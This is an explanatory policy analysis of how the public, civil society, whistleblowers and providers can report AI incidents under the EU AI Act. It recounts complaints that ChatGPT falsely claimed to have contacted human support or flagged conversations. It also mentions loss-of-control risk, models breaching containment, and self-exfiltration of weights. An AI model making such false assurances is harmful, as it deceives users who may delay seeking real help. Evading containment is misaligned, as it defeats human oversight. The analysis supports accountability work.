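# Public and civil society channels for reporting incidents and risks from general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act

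## General-purpose AI, the AI Act and the kinds of report

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on companies that offer AI products in the EU and on companies that develop the large models inside those products, and it divides supervision of these companies between the European Commission and national authorities. Companies must report certain serious incidents. Members of the public and civil society groups have more limited ways to report what they have seen to an authority, and which ones they can use depends on legal distinctions that ordinary chatbot users have little reason to know.

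In April 2025 a person in Pennsylvania complained about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reproduces the complaint, one of 93 the outlet obtained through a freedom of information request. The user, who had dangerously high blood pressure, had spent many hours over three days working on personal texts with the chatbot. By the user's account, when they asked ChatGPT to save the work, it replied that it had already passed the matter to human support and was contacting staff every hour, and that they could rest because help was coming. No human had been contacted, and the files came back mostly blank. The user blamed the wait for a dangerous spike in blood pressure and asked the FTC to investigate.

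Gizmodo could not verify the story because the FTC had redacted the complaints to protect the people who made them, but a better documented case makes it easy to believe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian user. He found that the chatbot had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the exchange to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, Brooks wanted the company to fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users, and he was trying to report it through the chatbot itself.

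In the Pennsylvania complaint, the user writes that ChatGPT later explained its conduct by saying that its programming put the brand before the customer. This part of the complaint deserves less weight, because a model's account of its own motives is output from the same source as the false promises and proves very little about intent. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, but an authority needs access to the company to find out why.

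A user in Amsterdam who had the same experience in December 2026 would first have to work out whether the complaint is legally about ChatGPT or the model it runs on.

### Models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. An AI system is the product, which takes a person's input and returns text, recommendations or decisions. A model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface, according to the Commission's published answers to common questions about the Act. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answering, have no legal category of their own, and the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to them.

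The false promise of human support could have come from the model or from the product built on it. Training may have taught the model to give soothing replies whether or not they were true. Or the product may have given the model no way to reach staff and failed to tell it so. The user sees only a chat window and cannot tell which was at fault.

The AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in border control and law enforcement. It sets a lighter requirement for chatbots as such, which is that people must be told they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems carry no obligations, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put their share at 85%. A user can therefore have a real grievance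 about a system even if its maker has not broken any of the Act's rules.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models apply however the model is used. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties, unless the model presents systemic risk. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

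Under these rules, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or commissions one, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds a model into its own AI system. The model usually comes from another company, but the definition also covers a company that uses its own. By that wording, OpenAI is both the provider of the model behind ChatGPT and a downstream provider for ChatGPT itself. An employer that only buys its staff licences for an existing model does not become that model's provider.

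Supervision mostly follows the same division. National market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems comply with the Act, while the Commission alone supervises the obligations on model providers, through its AI Office. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 75(1) now also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems. These are systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure, even where one company made both the model and the system.

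If a hotel chain's booking assistant runs on an OpenAI model and misleads a guest, the guest would complain to a national authority about the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the underlying model. For ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both the model and the product because OpenAI develops both. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which may give the AI Office a second ground for supervising it. However, Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that this designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation. OpenAI's development of both the model and the product therefore looks like the safer ground for a complaint about what the chatbot wrote.

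The user in Amsterdam would therefore deal with the AI Office whether the complaint is about ChatGPT or the model behind it, but would have different rights in each case. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which for ChatGPT is the AI Office. Article 89(2), which covers complaints against model providers, names only downstream providers as complainants. The user therefore has a formal right to complain that ChatGPT deceived them, but may not have one to complain that the model deceives people, even with the same transcript as evidence.

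The obligations on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to providers to 24 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm COBALT notes. The AI Office could already monitor systems whose maker also made the model. The amendment gave it exclusive competence over those systems and over systems inside large platforms.

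### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The heaviest duties on model providers concern systemic risk, which the Act defines more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

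In practice, whether a model is classed as having systemic risk depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a provider that disagrees must provide evidence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Safeguards reduce the risk, but they do not remove a model from this class or end the provider's duties.

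Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, or by other adequate means. The Code singles out four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model might help someone to make or use them;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
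- cyber offence, where a model helps to attack computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of what people believe or do.

Of these risks, only harmful manipulation resembles the Pennsylvania complaint, and only loosely. One person misled about a support request is far from a risk to society as a whole. A thousand similar accounts of the same model might well be evidence of such a risk, but an individual user cannot know whether other users have had similar experiences.

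### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
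- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The definition of "serious incident" covers AI systems and does not mention models, but two reporting duties use the term. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(c) to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) expressly left the model providers' duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. That is unfortunate, because the model provider's duty is the relevant one for a general chatbot that is not high-risk. A model with no interface can hardly injure anyone, so its provider presumably has to read the definition as covering harm caused through a system that uses the model, perhaps one run by another company. The definition does not specify how far downstream the provider must look.

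The draft is still useful for its definitions, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) summarises. A system directly causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. It indirectly causes harm if, for example, a doctor relies on its incorrect reading of a scan and gives a treatment that injures the patient. Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and conditions that require a hospital stay. The Commission would count only harm from intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

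On that reading, the Pennsylvania case is borderline. A dangerous rise in blood pressure is harm to health, and the false promises may have caused it indirectly, but the complaint mentions emergency visits before the episode and none after it. If a healthy user had received the same promises and lost an afternoon's work, probably none of the four results would apply unless there was a breach of fundamental rights law. The definition excludes near misses because it requires harm that has already happened.

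### Five kinds of report

The everyday word "report" covers several different acts. They differ in who can perform them and in what the person has to show.

| Kind | Who makes it | What it must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | Any person or organisation, about a system (Article 85); a downstream provider, about a model provider (Article 89(2)) | Grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act |
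| Incident report | The provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) or of a model with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) | An event that led to a harm in Article 3(49) |
| Flaw report | Anyone who finds a flaw; the Act has no procedure for it | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm |
| Whistleblower's disclosure | Someone with a professional connection to the provider (Article 87) | A possible breach of the Act |
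| Qualified alert | The Act's scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |

A complaint requires an infringement but not harm, whereas a provider may have to report an incident even if nobody broke a rule. The user in Amsterdam has information relevant to an incident report but no formal way to file one. To use Article 85, they must present what happened as an infringement, most plausibly of the ban in Article 5(1)(a) on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The user can rely on a distorting effect without showing that distortion was the aim, but a transcript gives little evidence that the techniques were used purposefully. A downstream provider must include more in its complaint, which has to identify the facts, the provisions at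 issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits these complaints to suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

The Act provides for incident reports from outsiders in one narrow setting, the real-world testing of AI systems. Under Article 76(3), a market surveillance authority may suspend a test after "any third party" has informed it of a serious incident. Article 73, which covers systems already on the market, has no comparable provision.

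Flaws have an even weaker position under the Act. Article 3 now defines 70 terms, but not "flaw" or "near miss". A researcher who can repeatedly get a chatbot to claim that it has called for help has found a flaw before anyone relied on the claim in an emergency. That finding has no standing under the Act unless it also points to an infringement. The July 2026 amendment comes close to making an exception in its new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Whether such a system is lawful can depend partly on whether its safeguards correct "observed or reported misuse".

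Whistleblowers are in a stronger position than users because they can report possible breaches by model providers as well as by providers of certain systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who qualify, but not paying customers. Whistleblowers may stay anonymous. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains in its comparison of the two routes that customers can complain without any professional tie to the company but have to give their names.

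A qualified alert comes closest to what a worried outsider might want to send, since it concerns the model itself and does not require a breach or a completed harm. It can also lead the AI Office to evaluate the model. But only the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can issue one. The panel may add information it has gathered on its own initiative, which could in principle include users' accounts. Article 90 provides no procedure for users or civil society groups to request an alert.

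## Who may report to the AI Office, and about what

The AI Office takes formal reports by four routes: a public complaints tool, a complaints channel for downstream providers, a whistleblower tool and qualified alerts from the scientific panel. They differ most in whether a reporter may raise breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of model providers. Article 53 covers general duties, such as documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including testing, cybersecurity, risk assessment and incident reporting.

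Only downstream providers have an express right to complain about breaches of these articles. People with a professional connection to a provider can report breaches as whistleblowers. Everyone else, including chatbot users and most civil society groups, has no formal way to report them.

| Route | Who may use it | Can it cover Articles 53 to 55? | What the report must contain | Anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
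| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | No | Name and contact details, the country of the incident, a detailed description of the alleged infringement | No |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Downstream providers | Yes, and nothing else | A signed form with contact details, an explanation of the complainant's status, the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach | No |
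| Whistleblower tool (Article 87) | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Information about a suspected breach or harmful practice, with documents if available | Yes, if the reporter wishes |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel, by majority vote | An alert concerns a risk and need not allege a breach | The model provider's point of contact, the facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion | No |

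### The public complaints tool

RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* reproduces the text of Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain about an infringement of "the provisions of this Regulation". Those provisions include Articles 53 to 55, so Article 85 does not exclude complaints about models. The exclusion comes from the instructions for the web form, where the European Commission tells people not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, matters that belong in the downstream channel, or breaches of other EU or national laws.

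The Commission has a reasonable legal argument for this. Complaints under Article 85 go to a market surveillance authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, gives the AI Office the powers of such an authority for its work on AI systems. The AI Office supervises models under a different part of the Act, where Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a separate right to complain. They would hardly have needed that right if everyone could already complain about models under Article 85. A civil society group could answer that Article 85 is not limited to infringements involving systems, and that Article 89(2) does not deny anyone else the right to complain.

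The tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises under the amended Article 75(1): systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search among them. The AI Office has had exclusive competence over the systems it supervises under Article 75(1) since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital legislation.

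Where one company developed both the system and the model, the European Union left four groups of systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, which point 2 of Annex III covers;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, in the cases that Article 74(6) covers;
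- systems for the administration of justice, which are part of point 8 of Annex III.

Article 75(1) does not apply these exceptions to systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

The list on the Commission's web page for the tool differs from the one in the law. As PPC Land points out, the page leaves out the exception for law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. It also excludes all of point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems for the administration of justice and systems meant to influence elections, although the law exempts only the justice systems. A civil society group worried about an election chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model could therefore wrongly conclude that the AI Office has no competence over it.

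The Act calls organisations that use an AI system in their work "deployers". The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a Dutch employer uses ChatGPT to sort job applications, a rejected applicant who suspects a breach would have to complain to a national authority about the employer and to the AI Office about ChatGPT.

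A complainant who chooses the wrong authority may not have to start again. With the complainant's prior consent, the AI Office may pass a complaint to the responsible national authority or to an authority that protects fundamental rights. A national market surveillance authority can also ask the AI Office to assess a suspected infringement. The national authority must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. But Article 75(2a) allows these requests only for systems that the AI Office supervises, so a user cannot avoid the exclusion of Articles 53 to 55 by asking a national authority to make such a request.

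A user in Amsterdam who believes that ChatGPT manipulated them, contrary to Article 5, can submit a complaint in Dutch through the public tool and attach the transcript. The AI Office may use its investigative powers in response, even before it opens a formal investigation. The tool does not cover a further complaint that OpenAI should have discovered the behaviour when it assessed the model's risks, because that concerns Article 55.

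The Commission asks for names so it can assess complaints properly. This may discourage some people from reporting. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

### The channel for downstream providers

Article 89(2) is also broader than the channel the European Commission built on it. It allows downstream providers to complain about "an infringement of this Regulation", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, but the Commission accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. This restriction probably matters little to downstream providers, because they can take complaints about systems to the public tool or a national authority. The law also allows them to include in a complaint any other information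 they consider relevant, such as their own test results.

The Commission's instructions could mislead a small company about what it can complain about. They list incident reporting and cybersecurity as duties of all providers of general-purpose models, but Article 55 imposes them only on providers of models with systemic risk. A downstream provider that wants to complain about an unreported incident must therefore first find out whether the model is in that class.

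Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a tutoring app that runs on another company's model. If the model's provider does not supply the documentation that Article 53 requires, the start-up can complain by filling in the Commission's form, signing it and emailing it. If the model presents systemic risk, the start-up can also complain that the provider assessed the risks poorly. It does not have to show that this failure harmed its own business, because Article 89(2) contains no such condition. The start-up cannot use this channel to complain about the model provider's own chatbot, which it should report through the public tool, or to dispute the price of access to the model, which the AI Act does not cover.

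The start-up may still not want to complain, because its product depends on the model provider. PPC Land notes that the provider may see the complaint file when it exercises its right to defend itself.

That reason is likely to matter most for systemic risk. Missing documentation can delay the start-up's own product, so a complaint may be worth making. A poor assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon mainly affects other people, but the start-up would bear the commercial risk of complaining.

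### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, whistleblowers can report in any official EU language and anonymously answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The whistleblower tool also covers more subjects than either complaints channel. Latvijas Banka lists possible breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models (including Articles 53 to 55). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes the Commission as also welcoming information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A whistleblower can therefore report a danger without identifying a breach, whereas a user of the public tool has to allege an infringement.

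AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reads the eligibility rules broadly, as covering anyone who obtained the information in a professional context, including suppliers and people who work outside the EU. It also reports that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six at most. AIWI advised on the tool's policies and published its assessment at the launch, so its praise is weak evidence of how well the tool works. It acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

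Suppose a contractor in California who tests models for an AI company learns that the company left alarming test results out of its risk assessment for a model with systemic risk. They could use the whistleblower tool to report this as a suspected breach of Article 55 without giving their name. The public tool requires a name and does not cover complaints about Article 55. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that EU protection against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. But according to AIWI, this protection would not help a contractor whose contract falls outside EU law.

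It is less clear whether an engineer at the Lisbon start-up could use the tool. The engineer learns about the model at work, which would be enough on AIWI's reading. But the start-up is a customer of the model provider, and the Commission's phrase "professionally connected to providers" may not cover a customer's staff. If it does, the engineer could report a breach without the commercial risk of a named complaint.

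### Civil society and the scientific panel

A civil society group concerned about a model itself has the most to gain from the scientific panel's qualified alerts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk, which would bring its provider under Article 55 for the first time.

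The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's working rules, requires a simple majority of members to issue an alert, which is 31 votes when the panel is full. The Commission justified this threshold by citing the consequences an alert could have for the provider. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert.

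Civil society groups can bring evidence to the panel but have no right to have it considered. The panel may hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence, including for alerts. At least three members must request a hearing, and the chair then decides whether to ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing would suit a group with published test results better than one with confidential sources.

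A group can also write to individual members, whose names the European Commission publishes. Some of them work for civil society organisations. Any member may start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time, so a group would need to persuade only one of them to take up its evidence. A majority would still have to approve the alert.

Outside evidence could be valuable to the panel because the panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. At least a third of its members (20 when the panel is full) must first authorise a request for information. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the Commission can send it to the provider. A group that has already tested the model could share its results with members before they seek a request, and could help them explain why they need the company's documents.

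The AI Act's Advisory Forum is a less direct way to reach the scientific panel. The forum brings together industry, civil society and academia to advise the Commission, but it does not handle individual cases. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, as one of two co-chairs in November 2026. The panel's chair and vice-chair spoke at the same meeting, where forum members discussed AI companions and AI agents. A group with evidence about either subject could ask a forum member to raise it.

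The panel has already contributed to enforcement in ways other than alerts. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. On 23 November the panel discussed the scope of its first work on several risks, including harmful manipulation, and the AI Office invited members to propose further topics. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work do not mention any qualified alert so far.

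Suppose an NGO has tested a model with systemic risk for several months and believes that the provider badly underestimated the model's ability to manipulate people. The NGO cannot use the public tool because its complaint concerns Article 55. It is also not a downstream provider and has no professional connection to the company. It can send its results to members of the panel or write an ordinary letter to the AI Office, which may monitor model providers without waiting for a complaint, but neither option gives it the status of a complainant.

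The NGO could try to fit its findings into one of the formal routes. If the tests suggest that a chatbot built on the model breaks Article 5, the NGO could complain about the chatbot. But it would have to argue that the chatbot manipulates people in a way the Act prohibits, when its finding is that the provider assessed the risk badly. It could also give its evidence to a downstream provider that is willing to complain.

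An NGO could also become a downstream provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that offer an AI system free of charge, so an NGO that released a simple chatbot built on the model, under its own name, would seem to qualify. The Commission asks complainants to explain their status, so it could object that the chatbot was only a pretext, but the definition does not mention motive, size or commercial purpose.

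### Why limit complaints about models?

Downstream providers' expertise is one reason to reserve these complaints for them. A company that builds on a model works with it closely and receives documentation from its developer, so it can check whether the model does what the developer promised. Outsiders rarely see the developer's risk assessment, and many would have to guess its quality from a chatbot's behaviour.

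The other reason is workload. General chatbots have a very large number of users, who could write in any of the EU's 24 official languages. Many would report wrong answers or billing problems, and AI Office staff would have to register each complaint, check whether it was within the Office's remit and reply. That would leave them less time to investigate serious complaints.

The argument from expertise is convincing for Article 53, since downstream providers are the intended readers of much of the documentation. It is weaker for Article 55. A two-person company that has added a model to a booking app can complain about the assessment of systemic risk, but a research group that has spent a year testing the same model cannot. Adding a model to a product is poor evidence that a company understands the model's risks. Users' conversations may be better evidence of manipulation than anything a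 downstream provider receives from the developer.

The exclusion probably also saves the AI Office less work than it appears to. It may spare staff some investigations of models. But the Office already accepts complaints from anyone about ChatGPT and the other systems it supervises, so dissatisfied users will write to it anyway, and staff will still have to separate allegations about the product from allegations about the model.

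The AI Office could instead select complaints by their content. Article 89(2) already requires downstream providers to state the facts, the provisions concerned and their reasons, and national authorities must meet a similar standard when they ask the AI Office to look into a system. Under the same requirement, an NGO with careful test results could complain about a model, and the AI Office could reject an unsupported accusation. Staff would still have to read each complaint before rejecting it, and organised campaigns could produce many similar ones. That is a good reason to keep the requirements strict, but it does not justify excluding every organisation that has no AI product of its own.

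## How a user's report can reach the AI Office through the provider

A user who has no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model can still tell the company that developed it. If the company decides that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must inform the AI Office, and it may pass on the user's information when it does. The user therefore depends on the company both to recognize the incident and to relay the information.

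The legal basis for this route is Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The recital that explains the duty refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (European Union, 2024), so an accident inside the provider's laboratory can apparently count too. Article 55(1)(c) does not mention users.

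Take the user in Amsterdam again, with a worse outcome. They have chest pains, and ChatGPT replies that it has alerted a doctor who is on the way. They wait three hours and then spend two nights in hospital. For the AI Office to learn of this through OpenAI, five things have to happen:

1. The user tells OpenAI's staff, and not only the chatbot.
2. Someone at OpenAI recognises the message as a possible serious incident.
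3. OpenAI investigates what the model wrote and why.
4. OpenAI decides that the event meets the definition of a serious incident.
5. OpenAI reports it to the AI Office.

### Where people take their complaints

Chatbot users with a problem will probably contact the provider, if they contact anyone, because that is easier than finding out about the AI Office. Providers will then hold most of the evidence from users, and the AI Office will see little of it unless they pass it on. A notice in the chatbot explaining how to contact the authorities might therefore bring in more reports than a well-designed form on the Commission's website.

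OpenAI both makes ChatGPT and provides it directly to users. Complaints to the maker and complaints to the seller therefore reach the same company, which has the legal duty to report. A guest with a complaint about the hotel chain's booking assistant would probably go to the hotel. For the complaint to reach the model's provider, the hotel would have to pass it to whoever built the assistant, who would then have to pass it on. Article 55(1)(c) does not oblige the hotel to do this, and the hotel may settle the matter with an apology or a refund before anyone thinks about the model.

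Unlike a shop's customer, a chatbot's user may also lose a complaint by making it to the product itself, as Allan Brooks did, and believing its false answer that staff have received the message. The Amsterdam user could easily believe the chatbot about the complaint after believing it about the doctor.

### What companies promise to collect

The Act does not specify how a provider should find out about incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by setting out what signatories promise on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but statements that signatories "will" do something are commitments and carry more weight than the lists of examples. The AI Office can check whether a company that relies on the Code has kept these commitments.

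Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model's release, and Measure 9.1 covers the search for serious incidents.

| Subject | Words in the Code | What the signatory has promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring after release | "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" | To monitor the model, including inside the signatory's own products |
| User feedback | "collecting end-user feedback" | Only to take this example into account |
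| Reporting channels | "providing (anonymous) reporting channels" | Only to take this example into account |
| Incident forms | "providing (serious) incident reporting forms" | Only to take this example into account |
| Outside sources | "review other sources of information" | To review such sources; police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases are examples |
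| Direct channels | "informing such third parties of direct reporting channels, if available" | To tell users and others about channels that exist |

A signatory must therefore monitor its model, but it does not have to give users a form for reporting incidents. Measure 3.5 lists eleven examples of how to monitor, including bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), monitoring public forums and joint research with civil society. A company could consider a form, decide that automated analysis of its logs works better, and still meet its commitment.

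The AI Office could object if a company took this too far. The monitoring must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose, and a company probably couldn't monitor a mass-market chatbot appropriately without giving its users a way to report harm. But the monitoring is meant to establish whether systemic risks are still acceptable, and a programme can do that fairly well with statistics and still miss a particular person in a particular hospital.

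Measure 9.1 is more promising for users because it names them. Signatories "will" facilitate reports from users, downstream providers and other third parties. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in an indicator on companies' incident reporting, summarises this as enabling outsiders to report "through clear channels". That is more generous than the text, which requires signatories only to inform people of direct channels, and only "if available". Signatories can also choose between channels to the company and channels to the authorities, so a company with its own incident channel need not mention the AI Office. A company without one may have nothing to tell its users about.

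Because of the promise to review outside sources, OpenAI's safety staff might still learn of the Amsterdam user's case from a newspaper article or a widely shared post if customer support ignores the report. This helps people with an audience more than people without one, but it is a sensible safeguard because a company's own monitoring can miss what others see. Outsiders were the first to notice the German wiki incident of 2026, for example.

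### What the provider can find out

Once the right people at OpenAI have the message, they can investigate it in ways the AI Office could not with a complaint alone. They can find the conversation, check which version of the model produced it and what instructions the product had given the model, and see whether any safeguard failed. They may also be able to read the model's reasoning, which is hidden from users and which Samwald and colleagues list among the things a signatory might monitor.

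The company can also search for and count other conversations in which ChatGPT claimed to have called a doctor, which neither the user nor the AI Office could do without its help. A good report from the provider would therefore be much more useful to the AI Office than the user's original message.

This advantage depends on the provider having the logs. If someone runs an open-source model on their own computer, the provider will normally have no record of the conversation. When another company's app uses the model, the app's maker may hold most of what an investigator needs, including the instructions it gave the model and what the user did next.

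Logs also disappear, and the Code's recitals acknowledge that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. They give this as the reason for keeping track of it beforehand. Signatories promise to keep the information they gather under the incident-reporting commitment for at least five years, but that commitment is about serious incidents and does not clearly cover the file on a message that the company has dismissed. If OpenAI decided within a week that the hospital stay was not its concern, an official reviewing that decision a year later might find very little.

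The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office a partial remedy, the power to order companies to retain data and documents about the AI systems it supervises, which include ChatGPT. The Office can use this power in time only if it knows about the case. The Amsterdam user would therefore do well to save the transcript, report the incident to OpenAI and, if they can plausibly allege an infringement, send the AI Office a complaint about the product at about the same time.

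### The provider's judgement of seriousness

The provider then has to decide whether the harm was serious enough and whether its model led to it. More reports are probably lost at this step than the Code's detailed rules suggest, because the company makes these decisions internally and the rules give it a lot of discretion. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

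On these facts, OpenAI should probably report the incident. The user could argue that they would have called an ambulance if ChatGPT had not told them that a doctor was coming, and the definition of a serious incident covers harm to which a system leads indirectly. That makes the user's argument better than the one OpenAI could make, that a heart condition put the user in hospital and that anyone with chest pains should call an ambulance. OpenAI would not need to be certain, because under the Code a company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

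The answer would be much less clear if the user had waited three hours in great pain and then recovered at home, or had suffered no physical harm but been unable to sleep for weeks afterwards. The Code expressly includes serious harm to mental health but sets no threshold for how severe it must be, so a company that receives many messages from distressed people will have to set its own. Breaches of fundamental rights law are even harder to assess, because the company must judge whether someone, possibly the company itself, has broken the law.

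A provider would also have a weak argument if it claimed that harm to one person falls outside the Code because it is not a systemic risk. It could cite a recital under which signatories read all the measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But the Code sets a deadline for "a death of a person", in the singular, and the Act's definitions, including that of "serious incident", prevail over any other reading of the Code.

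Companies have reason to avoid reporting incidents, because a report is their own account of how their model hurt someone, and it goes to the authority that can fine them. To reduce this fear, the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data breach notification rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

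Providers also have reasons to report. The AI Office can now enforce the duty, and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about containment breaches show that it will ask about incidents on its own initiative. A company that did not report a death would be in a very bad position if the newspapers then covered it. But the threat of being found out works best for events likely to become public. When only the user and the company know about a conversation, and the user does not know what the law requires, the risk of discovery is small.

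The commitment on incident reporting gives users no way to challenge a company's refusal to report an incident. It does not require the company to confirm receipt of a user's message, tell the user whether it reported the incident, or give reasons. OpenAI may breach Article 55 if it wrongly decides not to report, but the public complaints tool does not accept complaints about that article. A downstream provider could complain, but it would rarely know that the user had written to OpenAI.

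A message can have some influence even if it doesn't describe a serious incident. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and signatories must consider information about near misses when they identify systemic risks. They must also reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office receives both the framework and the company's report on each model. Many messages about imaginary doctors could therefore change a risk assessment that the Office reads, although the company writes the assessment and might condense the messages into one sentence of a long document.

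### Deadlines and the report itself

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the harm.

| Harm | Time limit for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
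| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list as a separate kind of harm. It also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances". Providers that have not signed the Code have no fixed time limits, but Article 55(1)(c) requires them to report without undue delay.

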